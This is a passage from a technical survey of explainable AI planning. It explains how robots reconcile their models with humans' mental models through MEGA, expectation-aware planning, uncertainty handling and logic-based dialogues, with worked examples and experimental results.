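Chakraborti and colleagues also prepared maps for a study with people, and these give an idea of typical plan costs. On average, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, the compromises cost 8.5 and needed one, and the fully explicable plans cost 16. With these averages, the robot would conform when α is below 0.13, compromise when it is between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain fully when it is higher. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

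### Results for a Mars rover and a barman

The other tests used two standard planning domains. In one, a Mars rover has received an update that lets it carry all its rock and soil samples at once, but a Martian spying on it thinks it is still an older, very cautious version. The rover needs one action to photograph something from where it stands, while the Martian expects six, including collecting a soil sample and a rock sample and reporting on both. In the other, a robot barman can mix drinks with both hands full, but onlookers think it needs a free hand to pour or shake.

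Explaining the rover's optimal plan could take up to six corrections. At low α, MEGA chose longer plans with shorter explanations, and by α = 1 the rover's explanations had begun to settle at the smallest MCE. The next table gives the range for MEGA-approx over three problems.

| Domain | Differences between the models | Corrections | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 | 0–1 | 1–8 |
| Rover | 7 | 1–5 | 6–126 |
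| Rover | 10 | 3–6 | 53–1,062 |
| Barman | 2 | 2 | 2–45 |
| Barman | 7 | 4–6 | 58–4,184 |
| Barman | 10 | 6 | 953–5,576 |

The slowest problem took more than an hour and a half. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that this time passes while the robot is planning, so a user who asks for an explanation gets it immediately. That suits a rover that plans overnight, but a rescue robot can't wait that long before setting off.

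### Explanations as actions in the plan

MEGA treats an explanation as a list of corrections separate from the plan. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) instead makes each message an action with its own cost. The planner can then put messages and movements into a single sequence, which the paper calls a self-explaining plan.

To do this, they translate the robot model and the mental model into one larger planning problem that an ordinary planner can solve. The translation merges the models as the restaurant method did, but adds facts that record what the robot has explained.

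For example, the robot can drive from P1 to P2 only if the path is clear, but the commander thinks it can drive over debris. In the merged problem, the move has these preconditions:

- The robot is at P1, and the path is clear.
- The commander believes that the robot is at P1.
- If the robot has explained that it needs a clear path, the commander also believes that the path is clear.

The move changes the robot's position both in reality and in the commander's belief. A separate action, "explain that moving needs a clear path", has no preconditions, and its only effect is to activate the third condition. If the commander wrongly believes there is debris on the path, the move looks possible to them until the robot explains the rule. It then looks impossible, so the planner has to add a message that the path is clear.

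For a mistaken belief in an extra requirement, the condition instead starts switched on, and a message switches it off.

The translation grows only in proportion to the original problem. Sreedharan and colleagues use it to prove that finding a plan that works in both models, along with any messages it needs, is PSPACE-complete. Classical planning is also PSPACE-complete, so keeping track of the human's beliefs doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class.

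The translation can be this simple because the method makes strong assumptions. The robot knows everything the commander believes, the commander either believes or disbelieves each fact, and every message gets through. The robot also doesn't reason about what the commander thinks the robot believes about the commander.

### Opening a door instead of describing it

Physical actions can also correct a person's beliefs. In another version of the rescue task, the robot has to get from P1 to P17, and its map differs from the commander's in three places:

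| Place | In reality | What the commander believes |
|---|---|---|
| Passage P2–P3 | Clear | Blocked by fire |
| Passage P16–P17 | Blocked | Clear |
| Door at P8 | Unlocked | Locked |

A door opens only if it is unlocked, so the planner can assume that when the commander sees the robot open the door, they will realise it was unlocked. The robot doesn't need to send a message about it.

Most actions cost 10 in this example, but going through the door costs 20. The robot's best route, through P2–P3, costs 80, and explaining it takes two messages: that P2–P3 is clear and that P16–P17 is blocked. The route through the door costs 100, and explaining it takes only the message about P16–P17.

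| Cost of each message | Total through P2–P3 | Total through the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 101 |
| 100 | 280 | 200 |

The planner chose the first route when each message cost 1 and the second when each cost 100. The totals are equal when a message costs 20. Sreedharan and colleagues then allowed plans that look suboptimal to the commander, but penalized them. The robot still went through the door but no longer sent the message about P16–P17.

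This works only if the commander is watching, because a commander who is shown the plan in advance can't see the door open. Even a commander who is watching may be puzzled at first, when the robot heads for a door they think is locked. This can happen because the planner evaluates the whole plan against what the commander will know at the end.

The planner can also decide when to send each message. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest explaining an action before the robot first uses it, so that people don't have to reinterpret what they have already seen. This also gives the planner fewer possibilities to search. Messages are actions, so they can have preconditions. For example, a designer could allow messages only where the robot has a radio signal.

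### Making sure the plan also looks optimal

The merged problem guarantees that the robot's plan looks possible to the commander, but not that it looks like the best one. Without a further check, the optimal solution would be to tell the commander that P2–P3 is clear and go that way. The commander would still believe that P16–P17 was open and wonder why the robot hadn't used it.

Whenever the planner finds a complete plan, it tests whether the robot's physical actions are optimal in the updated mental model. If they aren't, it keeps searching. Sreedharan and colleagues describe this as a simple first approach and suggest ways to reduce the computation, such as working out the best plan only once for each set of corrections.

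A designer can make the robot always choose its own best plan by setting the message cost low enough. The total cost of sending every possible message must be no more than the difference in cost between the robot's best plan and its next-best one. A detour then adds at least as much cost as it could save in messages. If every physical action costs 1, the difference is at least 1, so with ten possible corrections each message could cost 0.05.

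When actions have different costs, the paper puts the gap at no less than the difference between the two lowest action costs. This isn't always true. If the actions cost 2, 5 and 6, and either of the last two achieves the goal by itself, the gap is 1, whereas the rule gives a minimum of 3.

### Is one large planning problem faster?

Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with a version of MEGA-approx on 15 problems in each of five standard domains. The models had five differences in Gripper and Driverlog and ten in the other domains.

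| Domain | Solved with the merged problem | Solved by searching through models |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 13 |
| Elevator | 15 | 1 |
| Gripper | 5 | 6 |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2 |
| Satellite | 2 | 0 |

The merged problem let the planner solve 39 of the 75 problems, compared with 22 for the search through models. In Blocksworld, where both methods solved 13, the average time fell from 2,319 seconds to 569. The new method also guarantees the lowest total cost, which MEGA-approx doesn't.

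The paper attributes the exception in Gripper to the small number of differences, but Driverlog had just as few and the new method did better there. The times are also less reliable than the counts. The paper gives a limit of 30 minutes per problem, but several of its averages are longer, and it lists 3,600 seconds for the domain where the older method solved nothing.

### What α stands for

Message costs in expectation-aware planning serve the same purpose as α in MEGA. If every message costs m, minimising the total cost is equivalent to using MEGA with α = 1/m. The routes in the door example have equal total costs at m = 20, so MEGA would switch between them at α = 0.05.

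In MEGA, the designer sets α. Chakraborti and colleagues say the choice should depend on who will use the robot, and that the robot could change α when the situation changes, for example when it can communicate more. They also suggest learning α from how often a particular person asks for explanations.

Deciding what the number should be is harder. The length of the explanation stands for both the resources the robot uses to send it and the effort the human makes to understand it, and these can be very different. A short radio message may be difficult to understand, and even a simple one may take a lot of resources to send from Mars. The choice of route also affects the people awaiting rescue, because a longer one delays help. MEGA compares all of this on a single scale, and it doesn't count the trust that a robot may gain or lose over many tasks.

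The book's more general objective gives separate weights to the plan's cost, the cost of communication, and how odd the plan still looks after the explanation. The third weight, which the designer must also choose, lets the robot leave someone slightly puzzled if removing the last doubt would take too much time or effort.

### Does counting corrections measure effort?

The same corrections can be easy or hard to follow depending on their order. For example, the Fetch could justify its plan with the torso rule and the tucking effect. If it gives the torso rule first, its plan looks impossible until the human hears about the tucking effect. Giving the tucking effect first avoids this problem, but MEGA gives both explanations the same score.

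*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) looks for the order of explanation steps that requires the least total effort, where the effort of each step depends on what the person has already heard. *Order Matters* (2020) develops the idea by drawing on research on the limits of human cognition and on how people learn step by step. A designer would still need to estimate the effort of each step.

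Judging the plan also takes effort. In the study that used the maps described above, some participants asked for an explanation even when the robot's plan was optimal on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that the objective should include how hard the plan and the explanation are for the human to analyse.

### Which parts of a plan to mention

A person who already knows how the robot works may only want to know what it is doing. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, measure the value of a statement by how much it tells such a person. The robot has a plan π_R, and the user considers several plans possible. The best statement o, which mentions one or more actions, maximises

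log P(o | π_R) − log E[P(o | π)],

where the average E runs over all the plans that the user considers possible. An action is therefore most informative if it appears in the robot's plan and in few others. Suppose the user is considering four equally likely plans of the same length. "I will go to the corridor" tells them nothing if all four plans include it. "I will leave by the bottom door" gives one bit of information if two plans include it, and "I will pick up the red circle" gives two bits if only the robot's plan does. A false statement scores minus infinity, so the robot never makes one.

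In tests on six planning domains, this method tended to start with the actions that achieve the goal, although they often come near the end of the plan. Once people know the goal, they can work out much of the rest. Listing the actions in reverse was about as informative for the first tenth of the plan, and listing them from the beginning was worst.

Persiani and Hellström then asked ten people to guess the goal of a simulated warehouse robot, which had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. The participants saw a growing list of the robot's planned actions and could choose from three goals or say they didn't know. With the informative method, they chose correctly 85 per cent of the time after seeing about two of the nine or so actions. To reach the same level, they needed to see half the plan with the reverse order and almost all of it with the normal order. Both differences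 were significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014), though the study was small.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) includes the method in a broader design for robots that people can understand. The method's measure could help a planner like MEGA distinguish a message that changes what someone expects from one that changes very little, but it measures information rather than effort. The method keeps the number of statements low, and Persiani and Hellström leave open whether people would find the order of these statements more natural than hearing the plan from the beginning.

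## Robots that do not know what their observers believe

MEGA and the search for an MCE both need the observer's mental model as an input. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that the robot has only its own estimate of that model. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may leave out a correction that the person needs.

### Where an estimate can come from

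A robot or its designer can estimate the mental model in several ways:

- The designer can write down what people are likely to expect, or assume that they know nothing about the task.
- The designer can sort earlier users into types and prepare a model for each. The robot then has to work out which type a new user belongs to.
- The robot can keep track of what the person has seen and heard. For example, a rescue robot can start with the commander's old map and update it with every message it sends.
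- The robot can infer people's beliefs from how they act.
- The designer can consider what the robot's appearance leads people to expect.

Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that watching people do a task themselves shows how they would do it, but not what they think the robot can do. Watching them steer the robot gives better evidence. For example, someone who drives the Fetch without tucking its arm probably doesn't know that the arm has to be tucked.

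In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine published a method that uses people's actions to infer their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues note that this method requires the person and the robot to have the same reward function, meaning they value the same outcomes. The person must also be able to demonstrate the task, but a supervisor may notice that a robot's behaviour is odd without knowing what it should do instead.

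In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots and asked what explanations they would expect from it for ten chores. Most answers referred to mental capacities, such as knowing, wanting or perceiving something. The share was 64 per cent for the least human-like robot, 72 per cent for the next and 74 per cent for the most human-like.

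The correlation with appearance was weak (ρ = 0.18, p = 0.018), and each level of human likeness had only one robot, so other features may have caused the difference. The high share for the machine-like robot may matter more to a designer, because it suggests that people assume a household robot can perceive and reason whatever it looks like. But the designer would still have to fill in most of the model, because this result doesn't show which preconditions or effects people think the robot's actions have.

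### One explanation for several possible models

A robot can also plan for several mental models at once. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) divide the robot's estimate of the person's model into items that are certainly in it and items that may be. An item can be a fact, a precondition or an effect, and each uncertain item has a probability p of being in the model. With k uncertain items, there are 2^k possible models. A model's probability is the product of p for every uncertain item it includes and 1 − p for every one it omits.

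The robustness of a model update E is the total probability of the models in which it explains the plan:

R(E) = Σ P(M), over all possible models M in which π is optimal after the update E.

An explanation is "conformant" if R(E) = 1, meaning that it works whichever of these models the person has.

The same method can explain a plan to several people. Suppose two colleagues watch the office robot turn towards the lobby. Ana hasn't seen the boxes in the corridor but knows the lobby door is unlocked. Ben has seen the boxes but thinks the door is locked. The robot combines their beliefs into one model in which both facts are uncertain, so it represents four possible models.

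| Possible model | Expected plan | Explained by "there are boxes"? | Explained by "the door is unlocked"? | Explained by both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor clear, door unlocked (Ana) | Corridor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corridor blocked, door locked (Ben) | Clear the boxes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corridor clear, door locked | Corridor | No | No | Yes |
| Corridor blocked, door unlocked | Lobby | Yes | Yes | Yes |

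The robot has to give both corrections, so each colleague hears one thing they already knew. If it could speak to them separately, one correction each would be enough. Combining the models also adds sets of beliefs that neither person holds, such as the one in the third row. This doesn't change the explanation here, but it can make an explanation longer than the actual observers need.

Suppose the robot has only one observer, and there is a 0.8 probability that this person thinks the corridor is clear and a 0.1 probability that they think the door is locked. Mentioning only the boxes has a robustness of 0.9, and mentioning only the door has a robustness of 0.2. A designer who could accept a one-in-ten chance of leaving the person puzzled might choose to mention only the boxes.

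Ten uncertain items produce 1,024 possible models, but the robot can show that a plan is optimal in all of them by testing it in only two. In the easiest model, every uncertain item is set in the robot's favour, and in the hardest, every item is set against it. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them. If it is also optimal in the easiest model, it is optimal in the others, because any plan that works in another model also works in the easiest one.

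### Asking before explaining

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a rescue robot that is unsure about four aspects of the commander's model, which gives 16 possible models. The conformant explanation has three corrections: the robot can't use its hands, clearing a passage requires hands, and one of the paths is blocked. The commander already knew that clearing a passage requires hands. They warn that redundant information like this can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

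The robot can avoid this by asking what the person believes before it explains. It then needs a plan for the conversation, with a branch for each possible answer. A standard search for such plans adds up the costs of both branches, which makes questions look expensive. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore discount the longer branch:

cost = shorter branch + γ · longer branch.

Suppose a question has the same cost as one message. One answer ends the conversation, and the other means the robot must still send three messages. The standard cost of asking is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, so the robot would do better to send the three messages without asking. With γ = 0.5 the cost of asking is 2.5, so the robot asks. The formula leaves out how likely each answer is, even though the uncertain model contains those probabilities.

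In a faster version, the robot guesses the uncertain items, finds an explanation that works if the guesses are right, and then checks those guesses with the person. If a guess is wrong, the robot continues the search with the new information.

Asking questions can also leave a person with false beliefs. A colleague who thinks that painters have closed the corridor would already expect the robot to use the lobby. The robot would learn that its plan needs no explanation, and the colleague would keep the false belief about the painters. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that taking advantage of someone's ignorance in this way could count as lying by omission.

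### Finding the right level of detail

A designer can use simplified models, like the one in the Fetch example that left out the robot's posture, instead of listing possible misunderstandings. Sreedharan and colleagues first developed this idea in a framework called hierarchical expertise level modeling (HELM). Leaving out a set of facts Λ turns each state s into s \ Λ and removes the same facts from the goal and from every action's preconditions and effects.

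Removing facts also removes restrictions, so every plan that works in the robot's model also works in the simpler one, as do some plans that would fail in reality. If Λ contains every fact, the person thinks any plan would work. The robot only needs to show that the person's alternative is impossible, because the person already believes that the robot's own plan is possible.

Suppose the person who ignores the Fetch's posture asks why it doesn't pick up the block, move and put it down. The possible levels of detail are as follows:

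| Facts included | Does the suggested plan work? |
|---|---|
| Positions only | Yes |
| Positions and arm | No |
| Positions and torso | No |
| Positions, arm and torso | No |

The robot can use the person's question to work out which model in this table they have. They think the plan would work, so if they reason correctly, their model must be the one with positions only. The robot can then add the arm to that model and explain that it must tuck its arm before moving. It doesn't have to mention the torso.

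If the robot underestimates how much someone knows, it may tell them more than necessary, but the explanation still works. The method is less reliable when people have false beliefs rather than gaps in their knowledge. If someone thinks the Fetch can't tuck its arm while holding a block, the robot's plan will look impossible to them. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting people ask about the steps they think are invalid. The version in their book also covers only alternatives that fail, so it couldn't explain why the office robot didn't clear the boxes, a plan that works but is less efficient.

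### Learning which messages help

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues let the robot learn which messages make its behaviour acceptable without writing down a mental model. Their example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute. It sometimes detours to a station where it can recharge and where fragile boxes are inspected. A new employee finds the detours odd.

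The employee could mark the odd actions, as people did with the rover's plans, but this wouldn't show the robot what to tell the employee. For example, if the robot is going to the station to recharge, it could say that the station charges its battery, but an employee who thought the battery was full would still be puzzled.

Sreedharan and colleagues therefore train a program to predict people's reactions after different messages. For each step, L is 1 if a person who has received the messages m would find the step explicable, and 0 otherwise. The robot chooses the messages that minimise

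C(m) + α · Σ (1 − L),

where C(m) is the cost of the messages and the sum counts the steps that still look odd. Suppose a detour has three odd steps, each message costs 1, and α is 1. The total without a message is 3. If one message would make all three steps acceptable, sending it lowers the total to 1.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated users, made by changing three settings in the robot's model, such as its goal or how often it slips. A decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of simple tests to the data, learned the effects of the messages well.

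They then recruited 45 online workers. Each person watched eight runs of the warehouse robot, received one of seven messages after each of the first seven runs, and marked the steps that looked odd. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing odd in the first run. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's answers had an average cross-validation score of 0.935.

The model also found a shorter explanation than an MCE. It predicted that people would accept the detour if the robot told them only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. They could then work out that this box was fragile. An MCE would have included both facts.

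The score is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of steps that people found acceptable. If that share was high, a program that always predicted "acceptable" would also have scored well. The participants had also received the same background information and passed a test on it, so the result doesn't show that the method works for people with different beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups and training a separate model for each.

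They also point out that the method does not require its messages to be true. Unlike ordinary model reconciliation, it would choose a false message if that were an easier way to get people to accept the robot's behaviour. The designer therefore has to make sure every available message is true.

### Beliefs that change while the robot acts

People also learn about a robot by watching it. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a rescue robot that is sensitive to heat. Its supervisor doesn't know this and expects it to take the shortest path, through a long corridor next to a fire. When the robot goes another way, the supervisor may conclude that it is avoiding the fire. They would then expect it to keep avoiding fire, so a later shortcut past the flames would confuse them, even if it was short enough to be safe.

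Hanni and Zhang score a plan with T actions by

E_A(π) = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_M P(a_t | M) · b_t(M).

Here P(a_t | M) is the probability that someone with mental model M would expect action a_t next, and b_t(M) is the probability of M after the observer has seen the first t actions. The robot chooses the plan with the highest E_A(π) − γ · C(π, M^R), where γ is the weight on cost.

For example, a taxi driver can pick up guests who are nearby or far away, and distant guests pay more. An observer gives heavy traffic a probability of 0.2. They would expect the taxi to choose a nearby guest with probability 0.7 in heavy traffic and 0.1 in light traffic, which is 0.22 overall. If these expectations stay the same and beliefs follow Bayes' rule, three nearby pick-ups have this effect:

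| Nearby pick-ups seen | Probability of heavy traffic | Score for the latest pick-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The average score is 0.61. If the observer's beliefs never changed, every pick-up would score 0.22. The first pick-up scores 0.48 because b_t already includes what the observer learned from that pick-up. The score therefore measures how sensible an action looks in hindsight, and a plan can score well even if its first action surprises the observer.

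Hanni and Zhang tested their method on a similar task with 60 people, 20 for each of three plans. A taxi had to pick up four of eight guests, and the distant ones paid double. The researchers told participants it was early morning, so that they would expect light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. Participants saw the taxi's schedule one guest at a time and said what they thought the traffic was like.

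| Plan | Guests chosen | Payoff | E_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Far, near, far, near | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Explicable with fixed beliefs | Far, far, far, far | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Active explicable | Far, near, near, near | 4.2 | 0.143 |

People who saw the active explicable plan came to believe that traffic was heavy. The optimal plan left observers with mixed views because it switched between near and distant guests. The fixed-belief plan gave the wrong impression that traffic was light, and it lost money. This is a practical version of the earlier objection that explicable behaviour can amount to a white lie.

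The study shows that people update their beliefs from a robot's actions, although asking about traffic at every step may have encouraged them to think about it. There is less evidence that they found the active plan explicable, because E_A comes from the model and not from their ratings. Participants reported a lower workload with the active plan than with the optimal plan (p = 0.016). The difference between the active and fixed-belief plans (p = 0.064) was significant only at Hanni and Zhang's threshold of 0.10, not at the usual 0.05.

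In a separate simulation with 16 possible mental models, the observer carried their beliefs over from one blocks problem to the next. The probability of the robot's true model rose slowly over ten problems because most of the robot's actions also made sense under the other models. A robot that relies on people learning by observation may therefore need many tasks to correct a false belief that one message could correct.

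### Degrees of belief

A person may also be unsure about a fact. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) represents the mental model as a set of weighted statements. The probability of a possible state of the world is proportional to e^w, where w is the total weight of the statements that are true in it.

An explanation then has two parts: ε⁺, the statements the person should accept, and ε⁻, those they should give up. If φ is the conclusion to explain, the two parts must satisfy

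P(φ | ε⁺) > P(φ) and P(ε⁺ | not ε⁻) > P(ε⁺).

In other words, accepting ε⁺ must make the conclusion more likely, and giving up ε⁻ must make ε⁺ easier to believe.

An office version of one of their examples shows why both parts matter. A colleague believes that the cleaners came this morning and that the corridor is free of boxes whenever they come. Each belief has a weight of 2. The robot is trying to explain that the lobby route is best, a claim to which the colleague gives a probability of 0.5. It says that there are boxes in the corridor and that boxes there make the lobby route best.

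If the colleague accepted both statements, they would be certain of the conclusion. But because they trust the cleaners, they think the probability that both are true is only about 0.10. If the robot also tells them that the cleaners don't always clear the corridor, and the colleague accepts that they didn't clear it today, the probability rises to 0.5.

Vasileiou and colleagues measure the gain from an explanation as the sum of two logarithms:

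log₂(1/0.5) + log₂(0.5/0.10) ≈ 3.3.

The published example rounds the 0.10 down to 0.09 and gets 3.47. The method for choosing between explanations adds a bonus for statements that the person already finds likely.

This standard is weaker than that of a conformant explanation, because any increase in probability counts. In the same example, suppose the robot says only that boxes in the corridor would make the lobby route best. This raises the probability of the conclusion from 0.50 to 0.55, so it qualifies as the accepted part of an explanation, although it would hardly convince the colleague.

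The weights can stand for two kinds of uncertainty. A colleague may be half sure that the corridor is clear, or they may be certain one way or the other while the robot doesn't know which. Asking the colleague would resolve the uncertainty in the second case but not in the first. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the robot already has the weights and leave learning them to future work.

### Can anyone check the estimate?

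Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, argue that a system shouldn't try to estimate the recipient's beliefs when one worker hands a task to another. The next worker may not have been chosen yet, so nobody can find out what they know. A model of their beliefs would be an "unverifiable estimate", and judging a report based on it would require more assumptions.

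Their system instead compares the computer's log of the task with the departing worker's notes. It marks where the two agree or conflict, removes outdated facts, and has a language model write a report from the result. They tested it on 13 unfinished tasks in a simulated environment inspired by healthcare. The reports preserved more useful information than either the log or the notes alone. A language model that received the log and notes without this processing wrote reports of similar estimated usefulness, but with substantially more misinformation.

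The objection is convincing for handovers, where the report has to be written before anyone can ask its reader questions. But the system's evaluation still makes an assumption about that reader, because it measures usefulness by how much searching a report would save a hypothetical recipient. No one actually took over a task in the study. The assumption resembles that of an empty mental model, which is sensible for a new worker but would produce needlessly long explanations for a colleague who knows the office well. Checking that every statement is true also doesn't show that the report contains the one fact its reader is wrong about.

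When people are available, a robot can test its estimate of what observers believe by asking them questions, as in a conditional explanation, or by comparing its predictions with new people's reactions, as in the warehouse study. Hanni and Zhang checked their predicted changes in belief by asking participants about the traffic.

The objection applies more strongly to the choice of possible models. R(E) = 1 means an explanation works for every model on the designer's list, but the calculation can't show whether the list includes the person's actual beliefs. Active explicability has the same weakness, because it assumes the observer's model is among those the robot considers. If Ana also thought robots weren't allowed in the lobby, she would still be puzzled after hearing about the boxes and the door, even though the robot had calculated a robustness of 1.

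## Explanation as dialogue: logic-based methods and the case where the human is right

An MCE, the shortest explanation that makes the robot's plan optimal in the mental model, applies only to plans. If both models are instead sets of logical statements, a robot can explain any claim that follows from its own set. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, call such a set a knowledge base. Let KB_R be the robot's knowledge base and KB_H the human's. A set entails a claim φ, written KB ⊨ φ, if φ is true whenever all the statements in the set are true. A claim needs explaining if

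KB_R ⊨ φ, but KB_H ⊭ φ.

An explanation is a set of statements E from KB_R that lets the human draw the same conclusion:

KB_H ∪ E ⊨ φ.

The best explanation adds the fewest statements to KB_H.

### A five-statement example

Vasileiou and colleagues give a small example in symbols. In an office version, the robot can't move boxes, and it has these statements:

1. The robot will take the lobby or the corridor.
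2. It takes the corridor only if the corridor is clear.
3. The corridor isn't clear.
4. It takes the corridor only if the corridor lights are on.
5. The corridor lights are off.

The claim is that the robot will take the lobby. It follows from statements 1, 2 and 3, and also from 1, 4 and 5. A colleague has seen the boxes and knows statement 3, but none of the others. The shortest explanation is therefore statements 1 and 2.

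To find it, the program assumes the opposite of the claim, that the robot will not take the lobby. This contradicts the five statements, and the program can analyse the contradiction with two kinds of set:

- A minimal unsatisfiable set is contradictory, but becomes consistent if any one statement is removed. One such set here contains the denial and statements 1, 2 and 3, and another contains the denial and statements 1, 4 and 5. Without the denial, each is a proof of the claim.
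- A minimal correction set is a set of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no unnecessary removals. If the denial and the colleague's own statement 3 have to stay, the correction sets are {1}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}.

Any explanation must contain at least one statement from every correction set. An explanation that left out both statements 2 and 4, for example, couldn't prove the claim, because all the other statements together are consistent with its denial. A set that shares at least one member with each of several other sets is called a hitting set, and the shortest explanation is the smallest hitting set of the correction sets.

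The program doesn't need to find all the correction sets first. In this example, it could work as follows:

1. It tests an empty explanation, which fails, and finds the correction set {2, 4}.
2. The smallest hitting set is now a single statement, for example {2}. The colleague would then know that the robot can't use the corridor, but might think there was a third route. The test fails, and the program finds the correction set {1}.
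3. The smallest set that hits both {2, 4} and {1} is now {1, 2}. The claim follows, so the program stops.

It never had to find {2, 5}. Each failed test also rules out many other explanations. For example, the first failed test rules out every explanation that contains neither statement 2 nor statement 4.

### Beliefs the human has to give up

If the colleague believes that the corridor is clear, adding statements isn't enough, because statement 3 would contradict that belief. In classical logic every claim follows from a contradiction, so the robot could "prove" that it should take the lobby and also that it shouldn't.

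The program therefore begins by removing a minimal set of statements, all from the human's side, so that the rest are consistent with the robot's. It removes conflicting statements even when the conflict has nothing to do with the claim. It doesn't count any of these removals when it looks for the shortest explanation, so an explanation that adds one statement could require someone to give up several beliefs. Vasileiou and colleagues contrast this with the theory of belief revision, in which an agent that learns something new tries to keep as many of its old beliefs as possible.

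### Is it faster than searching through models?

To explain a plan, the program uses a separate variable for every action and fact at every time step. If all actions cost the same and the plan has n of them, the plan is optimal if no shorter plan reaches the goal:

φ = "the goal is not reached after 0, 1, …, or n − 1 steps".

The program also checks that the plan works. For the Fetch robot's four-action plan in the earlier example, φ means that the block can't reach its destination in three actions or fewer.

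Vasileiou and colleagues compared their program with the A* search of Chakraborti and colleagues on four problems in each of three planning domains, with a limit of 1,500 seconds. They made the human's model by deleting parts of the robot's. The ranges below cover all twelve problems.

| Missing from each action in the human's model | Search through models (seconds) | Hitting sets (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
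| One precondition | 0.4–18 | 0.05–4 |
| One precondition and one effect | 1–141 | 0.1–125 |
| Several preconditions and effects | None finished | 0.2–137 |
| All preconditions | 130–356 | 0.2–145 |

The advantage was greatest when the models were very different. On one Logistics problem with all preconditions missing, the time fell from 271 seconds to 0.2. But the new program wasn't always faster. On the fourth Blocksworld problem, with one precondition and one effect missing from each action, it took 125 seconds to explain a plan, while the older search took 9.5.

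The program also solved 46 of 48 logic problems unrelated to planning within the time limit. One of the shortest explanations had 708 statements, far more than a person would want to read. When a robot's model differs greatly from a person's, the robot needs a way to find out which part of the explanation the person wants.

### Robot and human exchange proposals

Hitting sets speed up the search, but the program still needs the human's statements in advance. *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) lets the robot discover them through dialogue. It represents each side as a logic program, a set of rules that a solver can use to find plans. The robot and the human use the same terms for facts and actions, tell the truth, and receive every message.

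In each round, the robot proposes a plan and a set of corrections. The human adds the corrections to their model and gives one of four responses:

- The plan is optimal, so they accept it.
- Some of the corrections are redundant, because their model already agrees with the robot's on those points.
- The plan doesn't work, because a particular action lacks something it needs at a particular step.
- They have a shorter plan.

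In one example, block *a* is on block *b*, and the goal is to have *b* on *a*. The robot's plan has four actions: take *a* off *b*, put it down, pick up *b*, and stack it on *a*. The human thinks the last action is enough. The robot replies that it has to be holding *b* before it can stack it, so the human suggests picking up *b* and then stacking it. The robot replies that it can't pick up *b* while something is on top of it. The human's best plan now also has four actions, and they accept the robot's plan.

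The robot can infer some of the human's beliefs from the responses. Suppose the human objects that an action can't happen because a fact is false at that point. If the robot's model also requires the fact, the human must be missing an effect of an earlier action or something about the starting state. If it doesn't, the human believes in a requirement that doesn't exist. If the human suggests a shorter plan, the robot simulates it in its own model and looks for corrections that would explain why it fails. It keeps the possible explanations in a queue and tries the shortest ones first.

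The dialogue stops once the two sides agree on the plan, so their models may still differ. In the blocks example, the human also doesn't know that the robot can take *a* off *b* only if *a* is on *b*. This gap doesn't affect the four-action plan, so neither side discovers it until a later problem where it matters.

Dung and Son tested the method on twelve standard problems with six kinds of difference between the models. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds and produced the same answers as earlier systems that knew the human's model. Longer explanations didn't always need more rounds, and one with 41 corrections took only three. The new system was usually slower because both sides kept making new plans. In the most extreme case, it ran for 4,124 seconds and spent all but four of them on planning.

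In these tests, another program played the human. It always found its best plan and could say exactly why the robot's plan failed. A person who only says "that looks odd" would give the robot much less information. The robot also treats every disagreement as the human's mistake. If the human's plan uses an action that is missing from the robot's model, the robot suggests that the human delete the action. It never considers that the human may know of an action the robot can perform but its designers left out.

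### A dialogue with room for objections

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let the human argue back. An argument consists of a claim and a minimal, consistent set of statements that entails it. A counterargument is one whose statements can't all be true together with those of the original. Each side can make the following moves:

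| Move | Who can make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Human | To open the dialogue, or to ask about a statement the robot has used that the human doesn't yet accept |
| Support | Robot | To answer a query with a new argument |
| Refute | Either | When they have a new counterargument |
| Understand | Either | When they have no other move |

Both sides can use anything said earlier in the dialogue to build their counterarguments. The dialogue ends when the human says they understand. It must end eventually, because both sides have a finite number of statements and can't repeat a move, and someone with nothing else to say can always say "understand".

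An office version of the paper's example shows how such a dialogue can go. A colleague asks why the lobby route is best, and the robot answers that it can't get past the boxes in the corridor. The colleague objects that the cleaners are working in the lobby. The robot replies that they have gone home, and the colleague asks how it knows. The robot says that they left by the corridor door. The colleague points out that this door opens inwards, so the boxes would have blocked it. The robot has no counterargument, so it says that it understands. The colleague has nothing to add and says the same.

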